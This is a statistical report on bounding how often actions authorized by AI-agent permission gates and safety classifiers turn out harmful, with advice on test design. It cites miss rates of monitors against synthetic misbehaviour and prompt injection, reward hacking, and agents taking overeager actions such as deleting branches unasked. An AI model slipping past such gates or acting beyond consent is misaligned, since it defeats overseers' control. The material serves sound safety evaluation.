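# Bounding the adverse-action rate of authorized actions from a held-out test split

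## What is being bounded

An AI system that runs commands, moves money or taps through the screens of a phone often acts in two steps. The system proposes an action, and a separate mechanism, the gate, authorizes or refuses it. The gate can be a rule, a trained model or a monitor. Some authorized actions turn out badly, and the people who rely on the gate want to know how often. They can test it on a sample of proposals, ideally a held-out test split, meaning proposals that nobody used to build or tune the gate. The sample gives only an estimate of the true frequency. An upper confidence bound is a ceiling computed from the test results by a method that rarely gives a number below the true frequency.

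*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) describes a growing practice of placing a permission gate between a language model and the tools it calls, so that the model only proposes actions. One widely used gate is the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, can run without review, as can edits inside the user's project. A language model classifier checks nearly every other action before it runs. Users previously reviewed such requests by hand and accepted 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the classifier would review them by default on several paid plans from 14 August 2026.

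Other gates work from a numerical score. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that operate mobile phones. A model gives each proposed tap, swipe or text entry a risk score between 0 and 1, and the phone executes the action if the score is at or below a threshold. A second model reviews the rest and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) allows six outcomes, including a trial run in a sandbox and a request for human approval. For the purpose of a bound, these designs all divide actions into those that run directly and those that do not.

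Whether an action was bad is a separate matter, and somebody has to settle it by a rule. An adverse action is an action that the test's labelling rule counts as harmful or impermissible, whether or not the gate authorized it. (US credit law uses the phrase for something else: in Regulation B, as the eCFR prints it, an "adverse action" is a lender's refusal to grant credit on substantially the terms requested.)

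A bound on the adverse-action rate covers everything the labelling rule counts as adverse, however minor, and leaves out any harm the rule misses. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, tested a coding agent and labelled a program unsafe if it failed to compile, raised an exception or called a forbidden function. About 14% of the programs were unsafe under that rule, but a program that does not compile is mostly a nuisance, so the figure should not be compared with a rate of deleted databases. In Anthropic's test set of "overeager" actions, the label depends on what the user had agreed to. Deleting remote branches is adverse if the user vaguely asked the agent to "clean up old branches", but fine if the user asked for exactly that deletion.

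### Three rates with three denominators

Once every proposal has a label and a decision, there are at least three reasonable ways to measure how often the gate fails, and their results can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred for the same gate.

| Rate | Probability | In a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse-action rate | P(adverse given authorized) | adverse authorized actions ÷ all authorized actions |
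| False-acceptance rate | P(authorized given adverse) | adverse authorized actions ÷ all adverse proposals |
| Joint rate | P(adverse and authorized) | adverse authorized actions ÷ all proposals |

The numerator is the same in every row. Only the denominator changes.

The adverse-action rate is the share of authorized actions that should not have run. It is the rate to bound when a user lets authorized actions run unattended. In the statistical literature it is usually called selective risk. Zhang and colleagues define selective risk as the expected loss of an action given that the gate executes it directly, and distinguish it from coverage, the probability that the gate executes an action directly. Their loss can be any number from 0 to 1, so a serious error can count more than a minor one. With a yes-or-no label, selective risk equals the adverse-action rate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers*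 (2026) gives the sample version as the sum of the losses on the accepted items divided by the number of accepted items.

Developers of gates more often publish the false-acceptance rate, under various names. Anthropic calls it the false-negative rate and put it at 17% on 52 real overeager actions, or about nine let through. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), on self-improving agents supervised by an automatic checker, calls it the false-admit rate, meaning how often the checker passes a run that the reference standard fails. This rate is a good measure of how well a gate recognizes danger but a poor guide to how much danger gets through in use, because it leaves out how often dangerous actions occur.

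A study in Anthropic's announcement of August 2026 shows how the false-acceptance rate differs from the adverse-action rate. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier therefore let 116 through, a false-acceptance rate of 11%. The adverse-action rate among those 116 authorized commands is 100%, because every command in the set was dangerous. That figure reflects how the researchers built the set and has no bearing on what users of the product will see. To estimate an adverse-action rate, a test also needs harmless proposals in realistic proportion.

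The adverse-action rate also depends on which authorized actions are counted. In Claude Code, the fixed list allows thousands of file reads. Including them in the denominator lowers the rate without any improvement in the classifier. Either choice is defensible, but whoever reports the rate has to say whether they were included.

The joint rate suits someone who cares about the whole stream of proposals. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot that inspects machined parts. The paper defines the false-accept probability as the chance, over all inspections, that a part is bad and the robot passes it. It explicitly distinguishes this from the chance of a pass given that the part is bad, which few authors do.

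The CORA paper treats a rate over all proposed actions as if it were a rate over executed actions. Feng and colleagues choose their threshold by conformal risk control, a method that keeps the average loss on new cases under a budget. The loss is 1 if an action is both harmful and executed, and 0 otherwise. Refused actions still count in the average, so the method controls the joint rate of harm and execution. Yet the paper tells users that a budget of 0.01 means that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. This does not follow, because if the gate executes one proposal in ten, a joint rate of 1% means that one executed action in ten is harmful. The gap between the two rates can widen as the gate refuses more actions.

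*ProbeID* (2026), which covers checking the identity of the tools that agents call, also warns that a rule that rarely reaches a decision can have an error rate among its decisions well above the error level it guarantees overall. For this reason, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats the risk on accepted outputs and the probability of acceptance as separate quantities. It notes that ordinary conformal risk control bounds only a loss averaged over all outputs, accepted or not.

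### The observed rate and the true rate

Each of the three rates has an observed value and a true value. The observed rate is a fraction counted from the test results. The true rate is a probability that depends on both the gate and the process that generates proposals, and it can't be observed directly. Zhang and Kang write R for the expected risk over the distribution of inputs and outputs, and R with a hat for the average over the n samples. Repeating the test on fresh proposals will give a slightly different observed rate, but the true rate will stay the same.

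The difference between the observed rate and the true rate matters most when adverse actions are rare. If a gate's true adverse-action rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with 500 authorized actions will show no adverse actions about six times in ten, giving an observed rate of zero.

A "true" rate is also always relative to a population. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the Claude Code classifier with synthetic misbehaviour, and after improvements the classifier missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic cautions that this figure should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic. Testing a million more synthetic attacks would give a very precise miss rate for synthetic attacks, but the rate on real sessions would remain as uncertain as before.

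### What a one-sided upper bound claims

Write U for the upper bound. It is a number that a fixed formula produces from the test data, and the formula comes with a guarantee:

P(true rate ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the error level, the accepted chance that the procedure gives a bound below the true rate. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The true rate is fixed but unknown. U varies because it depends on which proposals landed in the test split.

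A user then compares U with a tolerance α, the highest adverse-action rate they will accept, chosen before the test. A typical claim therefore contains two percentages, as in "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of authorized actions are adverse", and readers often confuse them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which certifies automated clinical decisions, uses one number to limit the chance of issuing a false claim and another for the frequency of errors that the claim permits. In the example, the test has at most a 5% chance of producing a false claim, and the claim allows up to 1% of the actions that the gate authorizes to be adverse.

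A safety claim needs only an upper bound, U, rather than the two-ended interval that most scientific papers report, because the only error that matters is a true adverse-action rate above the bound. If the gate is better than U suggests, the user has been too cautious and may have kept a useful gate out of service, but the claim is still true. A lower bound would help someone trying to show that a gate is definitely bad.

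A two-sided interval also gives a looser upper bound than necessary, because it uses part of its error allowance on a lower bound that nobody needs. Besanson (2026), in *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority*, tested a gate in which a model reads documents, for example to see whether a change ticket records an approval, and a fixed rule turns the reading into "allow" or "deny". In five of six test conditions, none of 700 verdicts changed from "deny" to "allow" because of a misreading. The denominator is all 700 verdicts, so this is a joint rate. The 95% interval for those conditions runs from 0 to 0.0053. Half of its 5% error allowance went to the lower end, which was already zero and could not go lower. With the whole allowance on the upper end, the upper bound would be about 0.0043.

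### What the 95% refers to

In a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, the 95% describes how reliably the procedure produces a bound U above the true rate over many repeated tests. Once a particular test is over, its U is either above the true rate or below it, and the guarantee gives no probability for that one outcome. The most common misreading is that there is a 95% probability that this gate's adverse-action rate is below 1%.

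The two readings can differ widely. Suppose 200 companies submit gates for approval, every gate has a true adverse-action rate of 2%, and an inspector approves a gate when its 95% upper bound is 1% or less. Because the bound is valid, each gate has at most a 5% chance of getting a bound that low, so on average at most ten gates are approved. Yet none of the approved gates meets the 1% tolerance, even though each approval came with a valid 95% bound. To calculate the probability that a given gate is safe, the inspector would need a Bayesian prior for how good the submitted gates were, which the test data alone do not supply.

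Zhang and Kang resample their test 20 times, compute a bound each time, and report the coverage, which is the proportion of runs in which the bound was at or above the true risk. This follows the correct reading of 95%, which refers to that proportion. The coverage figures are somewhat suspect, since 20 runs can only give multiples of 5% and the paper reports values such as 95.4%, so they are more useful for illustrating the idea than as evidence that the bounds hold.

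*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) distinguishes a confidence bound from a weaker guarantee that looks similar on paper, the average guarantee that conformal methods usually give. A confidence bound applies to one gate whose threshold is already fixed, and its probability is taken over repeated draws of the test data alone. An average guarantee's probability is taken over the calibration data and the next case together, so it can hold on average even when the risk at the deployed threshold exceeds the budget. Feng and colleagues' guarantee for phone agents is an average guarantee.

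### A gate with no observed failures

From here on, we use one invented example. A test split holds 1,000 proposals, and the labelling rule classifies 150 as adverse and 850 as harmless. The gate authorizes 600 proposals, none of which is adverse.

| | Authorized | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmless | 600 | 250 | 850 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The gate is somewhat strict, since it rejected 250 harmless proposals, but it accepted no harmful ones. The observed adverse-action rate is 0 out of 600, the observed false-acceptance rate is 0 out of 150, and the observed joint rate is 0 out of 1,000, so a developer could truthfully report any of these as zero percent.

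The concern is the thousands of actions the gate will go on to authorize, rather than the 600 in the test. A gate with a small but real adverse-action rate could have produced this same table by luck, so we need to know how high the rate could still be.

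## Preparing the test split before any result is seen

The result of zero out of 600 in the example supports a bound only if nobody could have steered the test towards it, even by accident. So before seeing any result, the tester decides everything that could change the count: the claim, what counts as one trial, how to divide the data, which version of the gate to test, and which outcomes are adverse. The tester records these decisions and then runs the test split once.

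### The claim

The claim specifies a population, a tolerance α and an error level δ. For the example gate, it could read "In coding sessions like those of our customers in September, at most 1% of authorized actions are adverse, with 95% confidence." If the claim doesn't specify a population, readers may apply the bound to kinds of work that the test never sampled.

A tester who picks the tolerance α after seeing the bound U can always pass, for example by choosing 1.5% when U comes out at 1.3%. An odd tolerance just above the bound is a warning sign, especially if no document dated before the test mentions it. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, bounded how often a language model answers questions it should decline, and also explored a grid of other tolerances. Wagner warns that choosing a tolerance afterwards because it passed would void the guarantee.

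The number of trials also has to be fixed in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this a condition of its bound on false alarms. Anyone who keeps adding cases until the bound looks good needs a sequential method instead.

*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) tested a rule for deciding when a screen deserves extra measurements. The claim required both a 99.5% upper bound of at most 5% on unnecessary activations and a gain over a fixed plan. The rule made no unnecessary activations in 244 cases, so the upper bound was 2.1%. But its scores never reached the activation threshold, so the gain was zero and the claim failed. If the researchers had been free to drop the requirement for a gain after seeing the results, they could have reported a success. A gate that refused every proposal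 would likewise have a false-acceptance rate of zero.

### The unit of counting

A trial can be a single action, an episode (an agent's whole run on one task) or a task template (a pattern from which the test's builders generate many similar tasks). The choice determines which rate the claim is about. *G-CARB* (2026) proves that the harm rate per executed step can stay within a tolerance α while the share of harmful episodes exceeds it. For example, if every episode has 100 authorized actions and 30% of episodes end with one adverse action, only 0.3% of actions are adverse. That meets a 1% tolerance, even though nearly a third of the tasks end in harm. Someone who hands over whole tasks should therefore count episodes as trials.

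The unit also determines how much evidence the test contains. The exact bound treats trials as independent, but an agent that misreads an instruction at the start of an episode may repeat the same mistake ten times. One analysis in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) had 284 measurements from runs on 72 software issues and based its interval on the 72 issues. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) counts tasks, and notes that this is right for claims about a suite of tasks but not for claims about episodes.

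Separate episodes can affect each other too, for instance if one run leaves a file that the next run reads. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) recommends treating connected runs as a single unit unless the analyst can model the connection.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, simulated a policy that responds to demand, divided it into 24 components, and tested a method for detecting faults in those components from summary records. A false admission occurs when the method finds a stable fault signal in a component that has no fault. Before the test, they fixed the distinct physical component as the unit. They could have chosen a much smaller unit, since their schedule contained more than three million episodes and components appeared at up to three levels of demand.

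Zhu and Chang found no false admissions among 20 components, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance they had set in advance. Counting each component separately at each level of demand in the same simulation gives 0 out of 54 and a bound of 5.4%. They offer the 5.4% bound only as a description, which seems right, since if the method falsely admits a component at one level of demand, it may well do so at another.

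A tester who doesn't choose the unit of counting before seeing any results will be tempted to count whatever gives the most trials. A report that gives thousands of actions but not the number of distinct tasks they came from deserves suspicion. In our example, the unit is a single action, and we assume that each of the 1,000 proposals comes from a different session with a different task.

### Dividing the data

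The developer builds the gate on the training split and chooses its threshold on the calibration split. The tester then computes the bound from the test split. If they use one split for two of these steps, the gate may look better than it is, because the developer has already fitted it to the same cases.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, used a similar partition for a gate without a numerical threshold. Their gate is a language model that reads a text and replies BLOCK or ALLOW, so they tune its prompt instead of a threshold. They shuffled each dataset and used 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for testing.

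In the simpler of their two methods, they generate 20 candidate prompts from the training split and then fix the list. On the certification split, they compute an upper bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate, using a stricter error level because they are choosing among 20. From the prompts whose bound is within the tolerance, they pick the one that lets through the largest number of harmless texts. They use the test split only as a final check.

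The missed-attack rate is a false-acceptance rate, so only attacks count as trials. One prompt-injection dataset had 1,800 examples in the certification split, but only 903 were attacks.

Jawad and colleagues also redrew the splits of that dataset 50 times for their second method, which rewrites prompts during the search. At a tolerance of 20%, the method certified a prompt in 49 draws, and the missed-attack rate on the test split was within the tolerance in all 49. This is encouraging, but the draws overlap because they came from the same pool of examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 tests on fresh data.

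Researchers use different names for the split that gives the bound. Wagner has four splits and computes the bound on one called "certify". Besanson fits thresholds on one half of the validation data and computes bounds on the other half. *READY or Not* (2026), on agents for businesses, calls this split the "qualification" partition, and *Certify, Report, or Refuse* computes its limit on harm on a "safety" split. Most confusingly, *CP-Agent* (2026) computes its bound on "calibration" data. In this report, "test split" always means the split that gives the bound, even when a paper uses another name.

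A further check on unused data is still worthwhile. One of Wagner's models answered none of the 77 questions with false premises in the certification split, which gave an upper bound of 3.8% for its answer rate on such questions. On the later test split it answered 7 of 91, or 7.7%. That was still within Wagner's 15% tolerance, but anyone relying on the 3.8% bound would have been too optimistic.

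### Duplicates across splits

If the test split repeats cases the gate was trained on, the bound will be too low for new cases. A random split can easily repeat cases by accident. *RH-Detect* (2026) collects examples of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how people score its work. Several of its sources pair one prompt with both a hacking reply and a clean one, so a random split can put the same prompt on both sides. One of the benchmark's two ways of splitting therefore keeps all rows with the same prompt together.

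Checking identifiers alone can miss overlap between the training data and the test split. The training data and the benchmark in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) had no identifier in common, but 298 of the 950 benchmark rows, or 31%, had the same problem text as a training row. The researchers had reissued 34 statements under new identifiers. Leaving out the shared rows lowered the detection score only from 0.961 to 0.955, so the overlap had little effect in this case. A tester can recompute a result in the same way to find out whether leakage matters. The paper recommends removing duplicate texts before splitting the data.

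Near-duplicates are harder to find. In the later phase of its experiments, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared all pairs of texts by their three-word sequences and kept each cluster of similar texts in one split. Another check, which ignored capitals and spacing, found eight matching pairs across splits. Seven were in the earlier phase, and the eighth arose because the later phase reused an old training split.

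Comparing texts may also miss cases that share a template. Jawad and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but this would not catch the same injected instruction hidden in two different documents. The corpus used in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) contains many copies of texts wrapped in templates. The detector caught 94.8% of attacks overall, but only 85.8% of the distinct texts without a wrapper. The paper recommends recording the original of each copy, which would also let a tester keep all copies of a text in the same split.

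For the same reason, the split must keep each unit of counting whole. If the unit is an episode, all of its actions go into one split, since otherwise the gate trains on the first half of a session and is tested on the second. If the unit is a task template, all tasks made from it go into one split. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector of prompt injection in agents' runs, shares no template between its training, validation and test data, because a detector could otherwise do well by recognizing the task.

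### Freezing the gate

The gate must be final before anyone opens the test split. This includes its threshold, the version and instructions of any model it uses, the list of actions that skip review, and the code that turns the model's reply into a decision. If the developer changes any of these later, the bound no longer applies to the gate in use. A mismatch between the recorded and deployed versions reveals such a change.

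The parsing code should first be tried on other data. In an earlier experiment that Besanson describes, a language model wrapped each reply in code formatting, and the parser rejected all 3,000 replies as invalid. The gate refused whenever a reading was invalid, so it refused everything, and someone who checked only for unsafe approvals would have found no errors. Besanson now checks the replies on validation data and stops before the test if more than 2 of the first 20, or more than 5% overall, are invalid.

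### The labelling rule

The labelling rule has to settle borderline cases in advance. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), which examined what agents do after a command fails partway through, counts buying the wrong product as harm, but not putting it in a shopping cart. Without such a rule, a labeller who finds one doubtful action among 600 authorized ones knows that calling it adverse will raise the count from zero to one, and this could influence the label.

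The rule should also cover failed attempts. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which studies agents that use phones, labels each critical moment as a safe action, an unsafe action or a failure to act, because an absence of harm may only mean that the agent couldn't work the screen. If a gate authorizes an agent to delete a database and the command fails because of a typo, a rule based on outcomes counts the action as harmless, even though a more competent agent would have deleted the database.

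Labellers should not know what the gate decided. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested language models that judge agents' runs and can inspect files and databases themselves. A false note that an expert had already reviewed the run overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten.

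"Authorized by the gate" is a note of the same kind. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming success misled the judges less than notes claiming failure. But notes claiming success are the concern for the adverse-action rate, because they can lead a judge to label an adverse action harmless. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect without removing it, so it's safer not to show the judges the gate's decision.

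In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), the judges saw a prompt, a reply and a meaningless identifier, and the model that settled disagreements did not see the earlier labels. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) removed the system's name from each record but warns that labellers could still guess it from the style of the replies. Clues to a gate's decision can be much stronger, since an authorized action leaves a changed file or a sent message and a refused one leaves nothing. The tester can avoid this by running every proposal, including the refused ones, in a sandbox, or by having labellers judge each proposal from the situation before it ran.

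Relabelling a sample blind can show whether the labels are reliable. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, one author relabelled 60 episodes without seeing the original labels and agreed on 59, but the sample included only episodes on which the original annotators already agreed, which left out the hard cases. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had only 65% agreement on one of its three questions in the first round. Its published materials include the labels from before the annotators resolved their differences, so other researchers can check how much the resolution changed.

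### Missing and late outcomes

Some authorized actions will have no clear outcome, because the test machine crashed, the run timed out or the software could not read the output. Dropping them from the count assumes they would have turned out like the rest, which is often doubtful.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) had 500 runs on a simulated shopping site. Of these, 163 finished, 145 reached the step limit and 192 ended because the agent's output was malformed. The benchmark imposes the step limit on every run, but malformed output comes from the agent and probably occurs more often on difficult tasks. The paper's main analysis leaves out the 192 malformed runs. A bound on adverse actions that excluded such runs would leave out the runs most likely to go wrong.

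*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which covers agents that work at a command line, grades each timed-out run on the state it leaves behind, and 11.8% of these runs pass. But it excludes crashes and other infrastructure failures, which make up about 27% of all trials. If a gate's test were missing the same share of its trials, those trials could contain far more adverse actions than the tester observed.

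For an upper bound, the cautious rule is to count every authorized action without an outcome as adverse. *SpatialBench* (2025) similarly counts timeouts, crashes and missing runs as failures of the agent. If 6 of the 600 authorized actions in the example had timed out, the tester would record 6 out of 600 instead of excluding them and recording 0 out of 594. That may be harsh, and the tester can show both counts, as long as the plan specifies which one gives the bound. It also helps if the categories add up to the total, because readers would then notice an omission. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) does this by giving every run exactly one of three outcomes.

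When the gate gives no readable answer, the test should do whatever the deployed gate will do, whether that is to allow the action or refuse it. Jawad and colleagues treat an unreadable reply as ALLOW, so an attack that produces one counts as missed. Besanson's gate refuses when a reading is unknown.

Zhu and Chang keep separate denominators for cases that they could not assess. Of 72 combinations of component and level of demand, 55 had enough data, and these covered 20 of the 24 components. One of the 20 components then lost a usable comparison at a later stage, so the rejection rate was 1 in 20. The false-admission count is reported separately, as 0 out of 20. Adding the unassessed components to its denominator would have counted missing evidence as evidence of safety. The equivalent for a gate is to state how many proposals the test contained, how many the gate authorized and how many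 of the authorized proposals have a label.

Harm can also appear after labelling ends. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* points out that a record may show that an agent submitted a payment but not whether the payment settled. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) models this with a fixed delay, during which the harm signal stays at zero whatever the agent does. A tester who stops looking before the delay ends will see only zeros. The labelling rule should therefore set a window, such as 30 days after each action, and the claim should say "adverse within 30 days". If the count rises when someone relabels the same actions months later, the window was too short.

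### Recording the plan and running the test once

A plan written in advance protects against hindsight only if others can verify its date and contents. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) listed its system, data files, scoring code and hypotheses in a file before producing any output on the test. Each item was stored with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers ran each test once and dated a later amendment. Software can enforce some of this. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the program could open sealed test data only if the plan was on record and unchanged.

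*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes a plan to look at no results until all 60 training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it ended. The researchers later corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448. The correction may well be right, but they had already seen outcomes, so the plan cannot rule out that the results influenced it. They disclosed the whole sequence, so readers can judge for themselves.

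Running the test once also means not abandoning a run that starts badly. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), on auditing AI research agents, counts every audit started, even if it never finishes, against a fixed allowance for error. The tester needs a rule for unavoidable breakdowns, written beforehand. One part of the experiment in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) failed four times. Before the fifth attempt, a rule was recorded in the plan's log of deviations that another failure would count as missing data, and the paper reports it that way.

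If the machine testing our example gate crashes after 200 proposals, the tester should keep those 200 results and continue with the 201st, using the same frozen gate. Once the run is complete, the test split should not be reused. If the bound is above the tolerance, the developer can improve the gate, but the next test must use proposals that were not in the first.

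## Computing the exact bound, and why zero failures do not mean zero risk

After the run, the tester knows that the gate authorized n actions and that the labelling rule counts k of them as adverse. The tester computes the exact upper bound U from n, k and the error level δ. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of "hits" in n independent trials, without approximation. In our example, n is 600 and k is 0, the easiest case to work out.

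### No adverse actions in the test

Suppose a gate's true adverse-action rate is p. Each authorized action is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and if the actions are independent, all n of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 600 this gives:

| True adverse-action rate | Chance that 600 authorized actions include no adverse one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
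| 1% | 0.24% |

A gate that lets through one adverse action per 1,000 would produce the clean result in our example more often than not, so the result can't rule out that rate. A gate with a rate of 1% would produce it about once in 400 tests, so that rate is hard to believe. The error level δ settles where to draw the line between the two. At 95% confidence, U is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

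(1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With n = 600, no failures and δ = 0.05, U is 0.498%. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), it is 0.76%. A longer test with no failures lowers U, but no finite test brings it to zero, because a gate with a small enough nonzero adverse-action rate can still pass without a failure.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* proves this formula for the false alarms of an AI-text detector, and warns that a clean audit does not predict that the next one will be clean. If our gate's true rate were 0.1%, the next 600 authorized actions would have a 45% chance of including at least one adverse action.

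A short run without failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers how many clean approvals a person should give before a class of agent actions may run unattended. Ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. The paper also points out that the reviewer may have been catching the bad actions. Any rejection resets the count to zero, so the count includes only actions that a person let through. The clean run is therefore evidence about the failure rate with a reviewer present, but the operator needs to know the rate without one. A gate's test would have the same flaw if someone removed the worst proposals before they reached the gate.

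U is also a rate per action, so even when it is small, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. The zero failures in our example are therefore compatible with a gate that would almost certainly let through at least one harmful action in its next 1,000 authorized actions.

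But U is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far below it. To get a single best guess after zero failures, people sometimes treat the next trial as a failure, which gives 1/(n + 1), or 0.17% in the example. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, calls this estimate "not entirely unreasonable". As an upper bound, it has a confidence of only about 63%.

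The opposite mistake is to use the upper bound as the estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug safety guidance that does something similar. If a side effect never occurred in a drug's trials and doctors report it only after the drug is on sale, the guidance uses the upper limit from the trials to classify its frequency, which can make the effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that cautious upper bounds may backfire when used in later calculations, and that it is better to be candid about all the available information. U is therefore suitable for checking whether a gate meets a tolerance, but it is a poor input for a budget of expected losses, where it would overstate the losses from a good gate.

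### The rule of three

At 95% confidence there is a shortcut that anyone can do in their head. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the zero-failure formula becomes U = 1 − e^(−2.996/n). When x is small, 1 − e^(−x) is very close to x. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 then gives

U ≈ 3/n

For 600 authorized actions, the rule of three gives 3/600, or 0.50%, which matches the exact bound to two decimals. The rule is conservative because its result is always slightly too high. Even for n = 20, it gives 15% where the exact figure is 14%. The numerator is 3 for 95% confidence and would be 4.6 for 99%.

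Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934 in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. They showed how to find limits that contain the true proportion in a specified percentage of repeated samples, and printed charts for reading off the limits and planning the sample size. The shortcut, known as the rule of three, appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and its origin is unknown, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" explained the rule to doctors, and some people call it Hanley's rule.

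Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury in which a patient lost a limb or died. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% of operations for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. The smallest series included so few operations that the absence of such injuries is hardly any evidence of safety. Eypasch and colleagues add that a higher limit from a small series doesn't mean the operation is riskier.

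### Any number of adverse actions

If the test does find adverse actions, the same reasoning applies with "k or fewer" in place of "none". When the true rate is p, the probability of k or fewer adverse actions among n is the binomial sum

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i actions out of n. U is the largest rate p at which this probability is still at least δ. At any higher rate, a result as good as the observed one would be rarer than δ. With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, and the zero-failure formula comes back.

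For 600 authorized actions at 95% confidence:

| Adverse actions (k) | Observed rate | Upper bound (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.29% |
| 6 | 1.00% | 1.96% |

With the 1% tolerance from the sample claim, this test passes with one adverse action but not with two. The last row applies to the earlier case in which six authorized actions timed out. Counting them as adverse gives a bound of 1.96%, nearly four times the 0.50% bound from dropping them and reporting 0 out of 594. It is therefore well worth fixing whatever makes outcomes unreadable before the real run.

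The binomial sum is valid only if the gate is frozen, so that p stays constant, and the actions are independent. Besanson's study of document-reading gates shows how independence can fail. Misreadings turned "deny" into "allow" in 13 of 21,000 verdicts, but all 13 came from three contradictory documents, each tested under several conditions. A bound computed from 13 out of 21,000 would have treated errors from three documents as 13 independent failures and counted every document more than once.

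The binomial bound holds even though n is random. The tester fixes the number of proposals, but n depends on how many the gate authorizes. Once we know which proposals the gate authorized, each of them is still an independent draw from the population of authorized actions and is adverse with probability p, so k is binomial given n. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes the same approach to a classifier that may decline to answer. It treats the number of answered cases as random and applies the binomial bound only to those cases. *Learn then Test* (2021) likewise calculates the error of such a classifier only among the cases that pass its threshold. In our example, the 400 refused proposals are not used to compute the bound on the adverse-action rate.

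### The formula in code

Nobody has to solve the binomial sum by trial and error. The solution is a quantile of the Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1:

U = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k)

This is the value that a Beta variable with parameters k + 1 and n − k stays below with probability 1 − δ. We can derive it by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the n authorized actions and calling an action adverse if its number is below p. The count of adverse actions then has a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p. There are k or fewer adverse actions if and only if the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p. That number is known to follow the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. So the probability of k or fewer adverse actions equals the probability that this Beta variable is at least p, which is δ when p is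 the 1 − δ quantile.

Scholz derives the same identity by differentiating the binomial sum with respect to p. All the resulting terms cancel except one, which is the Beta density.

In Python, with the SciPy library:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

def upper_bound(k, n, delta=0.05):
    if k == n:          # also covers n = 0
        return 1.0
    return beta.ppf(1 - delta, k + 1, n - k)

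upper_bound(0, 600)     # 0.00498
upper_bound(3, 600)     # 0.01287
```

In R, `qbeta(1 - delta, k + 1, n - k)` does the same. A tester who writes their own version can check it against an example in Scholz, where 12 failures in 1,600 trials give a 95% upper bound of 0.01212334.

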